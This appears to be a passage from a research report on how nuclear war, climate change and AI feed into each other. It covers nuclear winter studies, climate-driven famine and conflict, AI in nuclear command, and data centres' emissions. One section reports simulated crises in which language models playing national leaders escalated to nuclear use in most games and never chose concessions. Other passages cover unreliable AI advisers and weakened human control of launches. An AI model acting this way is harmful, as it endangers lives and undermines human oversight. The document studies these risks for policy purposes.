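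Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulations used too little fuel and too much wind, and covered too short a period. They also said the simulations ignored the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which pushes smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers defended their choices on wind and duration and ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel. They agreed that the effect of condensation needed more research. They also accepted that their simulations had not produced a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres built mostly of concrete.

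Tarshish and Romps (2022) later strengthened the objection about condensation by finding that moisture greatly affects how high smoke rises. They concluded that researchers should not use dry simulations to study firestorms.

Romps and other colleagues have since found evidence from Hiroshima, the only known nuclear firestorm. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how they used a note, "CLOUD GONE," that the bomber's navigator made 97 minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 750 km away. A military memorandum records that haze, not the curve of the Earth, had limited the crew's view, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon. At that distance, the top must have been at least 11.3 km high, with 95% confidence.

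That is good evidence that a burning city can send smoke into the upper troposphere, the layer just below the stratosphere. It does not show that the smoke reached the stratosphere, although 11.3 km is a minimum height and sunlight can heat dark smoke and lift it further. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose this way and stayed up for months. But Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* reports that it lasted about 40% less time than the researchers had first calculated, and there was too little of it to test the predicted cooling. Hiroshima was also built largely of wood, so its fire does not establish what would happen in a concrete city.

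*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report requested by Congress, reviews the whole chain from explosions to effects on society. It gives no death toll because its committee did no modelling of its own. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and people would respond. It also thought some earlier war scenarios were too large, and suggested 150 warheads for a regional war and 2,000 for a war between major powers, compared with up to 500 and 4,400 in Xia and colleagues' scenarios. At the launch, committee members urged researchers to study the range of possible outcomes more and the extreme cases less, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

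Better answers may take a while. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces an October lecture by Brian Toon, one of Xia's co-authors, says that no US agency has started a research programme and that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes an independent scientific panel that will report to the UN General Assembly in 2027. The last comparable UN study dates from 1988.

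### How might a nuclear war start?

All of these models begin after the war has started. The evidence on how likely such a war is comes mainly from accidents, false alarms and crises that ended without nuclear use.

In January 1961, a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground without exploding. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming missiles after its sensors picked up sunlight on high clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The case recurs in arguments about AI in nuclear command. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate.

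Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin, including human error and the escalation of a conventional war. They found 60 historical incidents, a little less than one a year, that might have led to war in 12 of these ways.

This record is hard to turn into a probability because it is compatible with very different levels of danger. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 60 incidents were equally dangerous and independent. If each had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the true risk per incident was probably lower. But 1% and 0.1% both fit the record well. If incidents continue at the same rate, a 1% risk per incident implies a 56% chance of nuclear war over the next century, and a 0.1% risk implies about 8%.

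Some leaders and officials have estimated the risk during particular crises. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) notes that President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at one in three. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Well-informed people made these estimates, but nobody can check them. Bunn advises preventing crises between nuclear-armed states, because leaders in a crisis are more likely to misread events. Climate change could affect whether such crises arise.

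### From warming to hunger

The climate chain has no counterpart to Xia and colleagues' calculation. In 2021, Beard, Holt and colleagues, most of them at CSER, conceded that researchers still had no clear and credible mechanism by which warming could cause a global catastrophe. They proposed one, a "global systems death spiral", in which warming damages the ecosystems that farming relies on, such as soils and pollinating insects. Food shortages then feed conflict and weaken governments. Weak governments and armies at war protect land and wildlife poorly, so the ecosystems deteriorate further. Beard and colleagues did not estimate the strength of these links, so we cannot tell from their account whether the spiral would grow or die out.

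The effect of heat on average harvests is the best-measured part. Hultgren and colleagues (2025) studied six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions and estimated that each degree of warming cuts the food supply by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Under high emissions, adaptation by farmers and rising incomes would offset only about a third of the losses by 2100. A few degrees of warming could thus reduce the food supply more than the smallest war in Xia and colleagues' study. But the war would cut supplies within a year or so, while people would have decades to respond to warming.

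Simultaneous failures in several major farming regions would give them much less time. In "Climate Endgame", Kemp and colleagues cite a projection for the four countries that export most of the world's maize. The chance that all four lose more than 10% of their harvest in the same year is close to zero today. It rises to 7% a year at 2 °C of warming, or about one such failure every 14 years, and to 86% a year at 4 °C. These figures assume that plant breeders make no progress on heat tolerance, which seems too gloomy. And 4 °C is well above the 2.8 °C that the UN Environment Programme projected in 2025 for the end of the century under current policies.

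Kemp and colleagues say that scientists have neglected cases such as warming above 3 °C, though they do not say that a climate catastrophe is likely. They ask for research on four routes to mass death: famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases that insects and other animals carry.

### The dispute over food

Beard and colleagues posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. John Halstead, a researcher who had written about climate risk, replied that they had overstated the direct threat to food. He wrote that crop yields had risen by 200% since 1980 despite the warming, and that forecasters expected a further rise of 25% to 150% by 2050, whereas the losses cited in the paper were typically up to 20% at 5 °C. He also disputed their claims about phosphorus, water and soil erosion. His 200% figure is too high, since the world's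 cereal yields have risen by about 90% since 1980, but yields did rise, and his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Another commenter, who had studied the subject for German policymakers, agreed that the world as a whole was unlikely to run short of food. He expected some local famines because poor people could not get the food available elsewhere, but he worried more about the unrest and migration that might follow.

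The authors answered that a catastrophe consists of a shock and the way it spreads. They wanted researchers to ask how climate change affects critical systems instead of whether it is a catastrophe by itself. They wrote that it might do more harm by raising vulnerability and exposure than as a single direct hazard. Halstead agreed but said the paper still overstated the direct risk. He had also asked how likely a global food catastrophe was over the next 30 or 80 years, and the authors had no figure available.

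Halstead is probably right about average supplies. His argument is weaker for a run of bad years, since average yields can keep rising while simultaneous failures become more common. But the reply that climate change does most of its harm through weak institutions and conflict also makes the case for a catastrophe harder to support, because that case then depends on evidence about politics, which is much thinner than the evidence about crops.

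### From hunger to conflict

Researchers broadly agree that climate has some effect on violence but disagree about how much. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) questioned 11 experts with differing views. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought that poverty, weak government and a recent history of violence mattered more. They estimated a 13% chance that 2 °C of warming would substantially increase the risk, and a 26% chance at 4 °C.

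Beard and colleagues cite a survey of statistical studies by Detges (2017), which found that extreme weather has clearer effects on conflict than long-term climate trends do. The effects also appear stronger for small-scale violence than for wars between states, so the evidence linking warming to conflict is weakest for the kind of war that could become nuclear.

Displacement shows a similar pattern. Abel and colleagues (2019) found that drought helped explain how many people sought asylum between 2011 and 2015, because it made conflict more likely. The effect was clearest in western Asia from 2010 to 2012, when many governments there already faced uprisings. Beard and colleagues add that migration need not cause conflict, and blame much of the harm on bad policy and discrimination. This evidence suggests that climate change amplifies existing problems, and that its effect depends largely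 on conditions in the affected country.

### When the two threats meet

Climate change could make nuclear war more likely by putting pressure on nuclear-armed rivals. India and Pakistan are the usual example, because both irrigate their crops from the Indus and its tributaries. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that divides these rivers. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. The next month the two countries fought what Bunn calls the first large-scale air combat between nuclear-armed states. Water was part of that crisis, though climate change did not cause it, and less reliable rivers would give both governments more to fight about.

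Beard and colleagues suggest a less direct route. They read the 60 incidents as evidence that the world has avoided nuclear war because it could defuse crises, not because possible causes were lacking. Climate change might weaken that ability, so that officials mistake a false alarm for a real attack or let a dispute escalate. As far as Beard and colleagues know, nobody has rigorously assessed how climate change affects the risk of nuclear war.

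A nuclear winter would strike a world that warming had already damaged. The smallest war in Xia and colleagues' study cools farmland by at most 1.5 °C, about as much as the world has warmed since the nineteenth century. This cooling would not cancel out the effects of warming, because farmers have adapted their crops and planting dates to the warmer climate and the cooling would arrive within months. The National Academies committee warns that scientists cannot predict the effects of sudden cooling by reversing the results of studies on gradual warming.

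A nuclear war would also add to some of the damage from climate change. The committee expects it to alter ocean chemistry for a prolonged period, threatening coral reefs already stressed by warmer and more acidic water. People might also clear tropical forests to replace farmland lost further north. Xia and colleagues' simulations do not include this combined damage because they start from the climate of 2000.

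Physical models therefore support the nuclear chain from fires to failed harvests and the climate chain from emissions to lower yields, though not every step is certain, as the argument over smoke shows. The later steps in both chains involve trade, migration, government and war, and they rely on contested social science or mere assumptions. The link from warming to nuclear war relies entirely on such research and assumptions.

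## How could AI make nuclear war more likely?

Climate change would make nuclear war more likely mainly by giving hostile governments more to fight about. AI could act more directly, because armed forces have started to use it in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders. The issue came first in a horizon scan in the journal *One Earth*. Nobody has measured how much AI changes the chance of nuclear war, so the case that it raises the risk rests on arguments about how leaders would decide to launch and on experiments with simulated crises.

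A government responds to a possible nuclear attack in roughly five steps. Satellites and radars detect a possible missile. Officers judge whether it is real. Advisers give the leader an assessment and options, the leader decides, and the order travels to the crews who would fire. AI could make nuclear war more likely at any of these steps, or before they begin, by making a government more afraid of a surprise attack.

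### False alarms and lost minutes

Early-warning systems are already partly automatic. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information to decision-makers. The risk arises when officers judge whether a warning is real. AI systems of this kind learn from examples, and no recordings of a real nuclear attack exist. Developers must rely on missile tests and simulations, so they cannot be sure how the system would handle an attack or a harmless event it has never encountered.

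Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. About 99 in 100 of its alarms would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, 10 in 11 would still be false. But people might also trust the new system more, and if they became more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, the overall risk of a mistaken launch would rise.

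Short missile flight times make this harder. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less. Software that analyses sensor data in seconds could give the leader more time to think. But in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a US campaign group, argues that AI lets forces operate at a faster tempo, which may weaken human oversight of launch decisions and the plans behind them. Either could happen, but the leader gains time only if military planners on both sides don't use the faster software to speed up their own attacks.

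### Advice that people trust too much

A leader with ten minutes to decide cannot examine the raw data and depends on other people's summaries. If AI writes part of a summary, it can influence the decision even though a human makes the final choice. People tend to accept the output of a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias, and have less chance to catch its errors when they are in a hurry. A machine's confidence rating offers little protection against these errors. Stanislav Petrov said the Soviet warning system had given its highest reliability rating to the alarm he dismissed in 1983.

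Over-reliance on AI can also undo the benefit of having several sensors. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. But if one AI program interprets the data from both, a single flaw could cause false alarms from both on the same day far more often. Officers would then take the second alarm as confirmation of the first.

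### Hacked systems and forged messages

Attackers could use AI to find weaknesses in military software more quickly. An intrusion is more likely to disable a warning system or cut leaders off from their forces than to launch a missile, which normally requires codes and trained crews. The government that discovers the intrusion may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing to attack. If AI is part of the system, attackers can also feed it misleading data.

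Some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on them meant to slow a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one. Kimball notes that in October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces spoke of AI's potential "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Closer integration may make the forces more efficient, but it would probably also make such a mistake easier to make.

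Forged messages could mislead advisers and leaders directly. AI makes it easy to fake a video of a president announcing a strike, or a recording of a general giving orders. In 2016, before such tools were common, Pakistan's defence minister read a false news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The two countries were not in a crisis, and nothing came of it. During a confrontation, leaders would have much less time to check a good forgery. The current US nuclear commander, Admiral Richard Correll, has said the country must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

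### Could submarines and mobile missiles still hide?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack. Several states therefore hide some of their weapons in submarines or on trucks that keep moving. AI could help an enemy find them by searching satellite images and sonar recordings faster than human analysts can.

The speed of a search for mobile missiles matters a great deal. A missile truck that travels at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 60 km of where a satellite detected it an hour ago, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If the sighting is five minutes old, the area is about 80 square kilometres, or 144 times smaller. Submarines are much harder to find. One that moves at only 10 km/h could, a day after someone detects it, be anywhere in an area the size of Cambodia.

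The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 50% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all four is about 6%. At 90% each, it is 66%, which leaves a one in three chance that at least one survives, possibly with dozens of warheads. These figures assume that the chances of sinking each submarine are independent. A better method of detecting submarines by sound over the noise of the sea would threaten all four together, so the real chance of losing them all could be higher.

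The side hiding its weapons can also use AI to plan less predictable routes or make better decoys, and no software can recover a signal the sensors never picked up. A secure fleet may therefore stay secure for a long time. But a government can become more dangerous just by believing that it might lose its weapons. It might plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning, before the missiles land, or allow local commanders to fire without further orders. Either policy would make a false alarm far more likely to start a war.

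A frightened government might also automate retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, though a few officers in a bunker reportedly still had to approve. Such systems may remain tempting. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because humans have less control over them.

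### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers study how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play leaders in a fictional crisis. The early experiments date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run imaginary countries, with options that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but every model escalated at first, and most produced rare outbursts of violence or nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, although that game had no nuclear options.

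In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then acted. They did not have to do what they had announced. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

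At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The only game without nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2, which went no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns. No player chose any of the eight concessions on the list, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

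Three players reached all-out nuclear war, but only one of them, a Gemini player, chose it. The other two were GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a larger nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" in the other. Both times, the accident rule turned its choice into all-out war. The same accident at the start of a crisis would have done far less damage, because the error needed to cause a catastrophe gets smaller as both sides escalate. This is one of the more useful results for thinking about real crises, since it depends less on whether language models resemble people.

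Deadlines also seemed to make nuclear use more likely. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight with one. This fits the worry about short decision times. But deadlines came only with certain scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

### Why do the experiments differ so much?

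A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates of nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, and ran every version five times on each model, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

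Some of the gap with Payne's 95% exists because his games gave the players more chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because the players could provoke each other and the rules rewarded winning. Different versions of some models may also have contributed, although both studies included GPT-5.2.

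Jensen and colleagues found that the models answered inconsistently, which is their most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked once would see only one of those answers. Recommendations also depended on the country. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though the researchers note that this could partly reflect real differences in strategy.

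The format probably inflated some of these rates. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all four policy areas, only one of the 40 alternatives the models then proposed had a nuclear element. Most combined existing options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

These results cannot be used to estimate how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team had human players to compare with the models, so they cannot say whether people would have been more cautious under the same rules. Payne told some players that they were risk-tolerant, or that an opportunity might not come again. Real leaders might lose their families and countries rather than just a game, and they can consult allies, telephone the enemy or delay a decision. Payne suggests that models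 may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but he adds that no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use, and that this may partly be luck.

The experiments are better evidence about what an AI adviser might recommend, but neither study tested whether the recommendations would change a human's decision.

### What have nuclear powers promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle for the United States and China.

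Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept a demand for human control from the United Nations. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, 118 countries demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. The United Nations recorded 9 votes against and 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), and the other three (China, India and Pakistan) abstained. The resolution covers whole command systems, whereas national promises mostly concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons and so leave governments free to use AI in warning and advice.

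When Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation.

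*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. A human could be "involved" as a president who questions the evidence, or as an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds. Compliance would also be difficult to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but no method can yet verify whether an advanced model would make catastrophic choices in military use, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

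The armed forces are adopting AI. Kimball quotes Correll as saying in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission, where it helps to analyse large streams of data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that the safety and security frameworks to manage this do not yet exist, and calls on every nuclear-armed state to review how its systems could fail. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to let AI order a launch.

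### Could AI lower the risk?

People have made serious mistakes without AI, as in the false alarm of 1979. In 1983 the world relied on the right officer, Petrov, being on duty, which was a weak safeguard. Software that compared the satellite signals with the angle of the sun, or checked them against radar, might have rejected the alarm before Petrov had to. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI offers opportunities as well as risks in the nuclear chain of command, and they revisit the argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

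This seems right for tools that give people additional evidence, such as a separate check on whether a radar track behaves like a missile. The argument is weaker if AI replaces an independent check, since fewer people could then notice its mistakes. A government can add AI tools without removing independent checks, so the technology alone does not determine the outcome.

AI could also help countries verify arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. AI could count missile launchers in satellite images, which might make a new agreement easier to check. The same ability could help an attacker find the launchers, but targeting a moving launcher requires location data that is at most minutes old, while images taken a few weeks apart may be enough for counting. In principle, two rivals could therefore accept occasional imaging and still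 object to constant tracking.

AI may remain limited to support tasks, such as maintenance, translation and sorting intelligence, which would make over-reliance on machine advice about a launch a much smaller risk. But an enemy could still use AI to track submarines, break into networks or forge messages. A country cannot remove those risks by keeping AI out of its own command system, and promises to keep launch decisions under human control do little to reduce them.

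### Rivalry as a driver of military AI

Nuclear rivalry also affects how governments develop AI. A government that thinks its enemy will soon have faster analysis or better targeting has a reason to adopt similar tools quickly. It usually cannot see how carefully the enemy is testing its tools, so it may assume the enemy is cutting tests short and do the same. If the new tools make the enemy more afraid of a surprise attack, the enemy has a reason to hurry too, which puts more pressure on the first government.

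There is good evidence that rivalry creates pressure for speed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the US vote against resolution 80/23 to Trump's call to win a "race" for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". Bessent has said that American AI companies must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

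The evidence that this pressure has loosened safety checks on nuclear systems is much weaker. A vote against a UN resolution shows reluctance to accept outside rules, but it isn't evidence that engineers have skipped tests. The missing safeguards that the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes could result from haste or from the technology being new. Armed forces also have strong reasons of their own not to lose control of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement, though vague, shows that rivals can discuss limits while they compete, and Bessent said the competition would not affect the agreement.

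### What would show that the risk has risen?

Counting close calls would be a slow way to find out whether AI is making nuclear war more likely. Suppose incidents that might lead to nuclear war happen once a year on average, close to the historical rate, and AI doubles that rate. Researchers using the usual 5% limit for a false positive would have only a 54% chance of detecting the change after five years, and an 84% chance after ten. That assumes they learn of every incident promptly, but governments often keep incidents secret for decades. Counting also treats all incidents as equally dangerous, so it would miss a change in how close each one came to war.

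Changes in how countries operate their weapons could be visible sooner. The danger from false alarms would rise, even if none occurred, if a government that feared AI-aided tracking adopted a policy of launching on warning, gave local commanders authority to fire, or kept more missiles on alert. Letting one AI system interpret several supposedly independent sensors would also increase the danger. Evidence that the danger was falling might include fail-safe reviews that found and fixed faults, or published tests in which AI reduced false alarms without missing simulated attacks.

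Experiments with serving officers could fill the largest gap in the simulation studies. Researchers could give officers the same ambiguous warning with and without AI advice, make some of the advice wrong, and vary the time allowed. If officers followed the wrong advice more often when they had ten minutes than when they had an hour, that would directly support the worries about over-reliance and lost time. If they caught most of the errors even in ten minutes, the case for using AI as an adviser would be much stronger.

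## How do AI and climate change affect each other?

AI affects the climate most directly through the electricity and water that data centres use. This effect is well measured and fairly small. People also use AI both to save energy and to extract more fossil fuel, and these uses could help or harm the climate more than data centres do. A less familiar worry is that people will come to rely on the same few models to manage farms, forests, water supplies and power grids, so that one error damages many of them at once. Climate change also affects AI, because heat and drought strain the equipment it runs on.

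### Electricity, emissions and water

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, a little under 2% of the world's total. Their use grew by 17% from the year before, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The agency expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand.

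The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centres' carbon dioxide emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year, or 0.5% of the 35,000 million tonnes that came from burning fuel in 2024. This figure includes work unrelated to AI but excludes backup generators. The IEA's newer projection is around 350 million tonnes in 2035.

These emissions would cause very little warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C. If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes every year until 2100, they would add about 0.01 °C. Ten times those emissions would add about 0.1 °C. The IEA's latest outlook puts the world on course for at least 2.4 °C this century, as Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*.

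Forecasts for AI's electricity use are uncertain because AI is becoming more efficient while also taking on more energy-intensive tasks. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But generating video, or having an AI system work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Shortages of chips, grid connections and gas turbines make much faster growth before 2030 unlikely, but the IEA thinks demand could exceed its projection after that.

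Some US developers are building gas-fired power plants beside their data centres because grid connections take too long. Worldwide, 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants could be running by 2030. Gas plants can last for decades, so these could keep producing emissions long after grid connections become available.

Data centres' water use is mostly a local problem. In 2025 the IEA estimated that they consumed about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. That is less than 0.02% of the fresh water withdrawn worldwide, but a large data centre can strain a town's supply. In February 2026, people in Johor, a Malaysian data-centre hub, protested against the industry's water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

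### Does AI cut more emissions than it causes?

The International Energy Agency estimates that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what data centres would emit that year in its main projection. For example, better heating and cooling controls can save around 10% of a building's energy, and AI can spot methane leaks in satellite data so that companies repair them sooner. The total cut would equal around 5% of energy-related emissions, which the agency calls "far smaller than what is needed", as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Scientific American reports that researchers at the Grantham Research Institute in London estimated a larger cut of up to 5,400 million tonnes a year across transport, energy and food.

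Both figures describe what AI could do if people used it in these ways. The IEA says there is "no momentum" to ensure that they will, and that the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Its survey of energy companies found the biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* adds that many of the benefits are hard to quantify beyond individual case studies.

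AI could also raise emissions indirectly. The IEA estimates that world energy demand in 2035 could be 1% to 4% higher than otherwise if AI speeds up economic growth. The agency expects well-documented uses of AI to save about 3% of final energy consumption, which could roughly cancel out that increase. Savings can also shrink through *rebound effects*, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. For instance, self-driving cars might use less fuel per kilometre but draw passengers away from trains.

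Oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract more fuel. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes an interview with a petroleum engineer who described how India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used AI to choose three drilling sites. All three wells produced. The engineer thought AI was more likely to speed up extraction than to help the industry meet climate goals.

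The assessment does not include an estimate of how much carbon dioxide this adds. Burning oil and gas releases about 20,000 million tonnes a year, so a 7% rise in their use would cancel the IEA's estimated reduction of 1,400 million tonnes. AI would have to raise total world consumption by that much, which is harder than raising output at particular fields, because some of the new oil would replace oil from elsewhere. AI could therefore raise or lower emissions overall, and the outcome will probably depend more on energy policy than on the technology.

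### When many sectors rely on the same models

In *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) examined what might happen as AI spread through farming, forestry and fishing, deliberately leaving out its energy use. They drew on a literature review and data on 339 companies developing such technology. They also searched 186 statements of principles for responsible AI and found that these mentioned the environment far less often than transparency or bias.

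One concern is that people use AI models outside the conditions they were built for. Forest-monitoring models developed in Australia caused controversy when people applied them in Indonesia, partly for this reason. Climate change can create the same problem even where a model was developed, because a forest or farm may no longer behave as it did when developers collected the data.

Galaz and colleagues also argued that failures could spread from connected farms through regional food supply chains, and that automation could make farmland more uniform. Automation pays best on large farms, which gives owners a reason to merge fields and grow fewer kinds of crops. Such landscapes can be very productive, but they are more vulnerable to drought and new pests. The researchers called many of these risks tentative. Their discussion paper also listed misinformation, but the published article, *Artificial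 intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), leaves it off the list.

Schön and colleagues took up the subject again in December 2025, in an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six experts: two on farming and biodiversity, two on oil and gas, and two on waste. No panel scored or ranked the risks. The lead author selected the literature and coded the interviews alone. The authors say the interviews only illustrate their framework and cannot show how common a problem is.

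Their framework starts with four conditions: a few powerful companies, weak regulation, pressure for profit and technology that outsiders cannot inspect. These feed seven mechanisms that can amplify environmental harm, including rebound effects, biased data and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The assessment describes three ways in which AI failures could then spread:

- One model's faulty output becomes another model's input.
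- Several AI systems interact and produce a failure that none would have caused alone.
- Many sectors rely on the same underlying model and fail together, which is a common cause rather than a cascade.

The most concrete evidence comes from the waste industry. One interviewee's team trained a model to sort rubbish at one US recycling plant, and it failed at another plant nearby. The other interviewee's company tried to build a universal model for all kinds of waste, but gave up and now builds models for individual sites, sometimes within a week. That interviewee said some competitors still use a single model everywhere. These examples show that models can fail in unfamiliar settings, but also that such failures can give companies a reason to stop using one model for every site.

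Schön and colleagues concede that the evidence for large-scale damage to ecosystems has not yet been quantified. For now, the idea that one faulty model could harm farms or forests across several regions is a reasonable conjecture.

### What do heat and drought do to AI?

Hot weather strains data centres when everyone else also wants more electricity. World electricity demand grew by 4.4% in 2024, partly because of intense heatwaves, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. Evans reports that the energy people need for cooling is set to overtake the energy they need for heating in 2026.

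Heat has already shut down data centres. In July 2022, when the temperature in England passed 40 °C for the first time, cooling failures disrupted Google and Oracle data centres in London. Both data centres at Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital group, failed on the same day. Drought can also affect the supply of chips. In 2021 Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, cut off irrigation to large areas of farmland to save water for homes and industry, which helped keep the chip factories running.

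These disruptions are well documented, but they were local and mostly brief. Large companies can often move computing work to another region, though a hospital with its own servers may not be able to. Data centres could also help a strained grid by using less power at peak times or drawing on their batteries. The danger would be greater if a power or water utility could not operate without AI, because a heatwave could then disable the AI just as demand peaked. The hospital's experience gives this some support, but such a failure across a whole region is conjecture.

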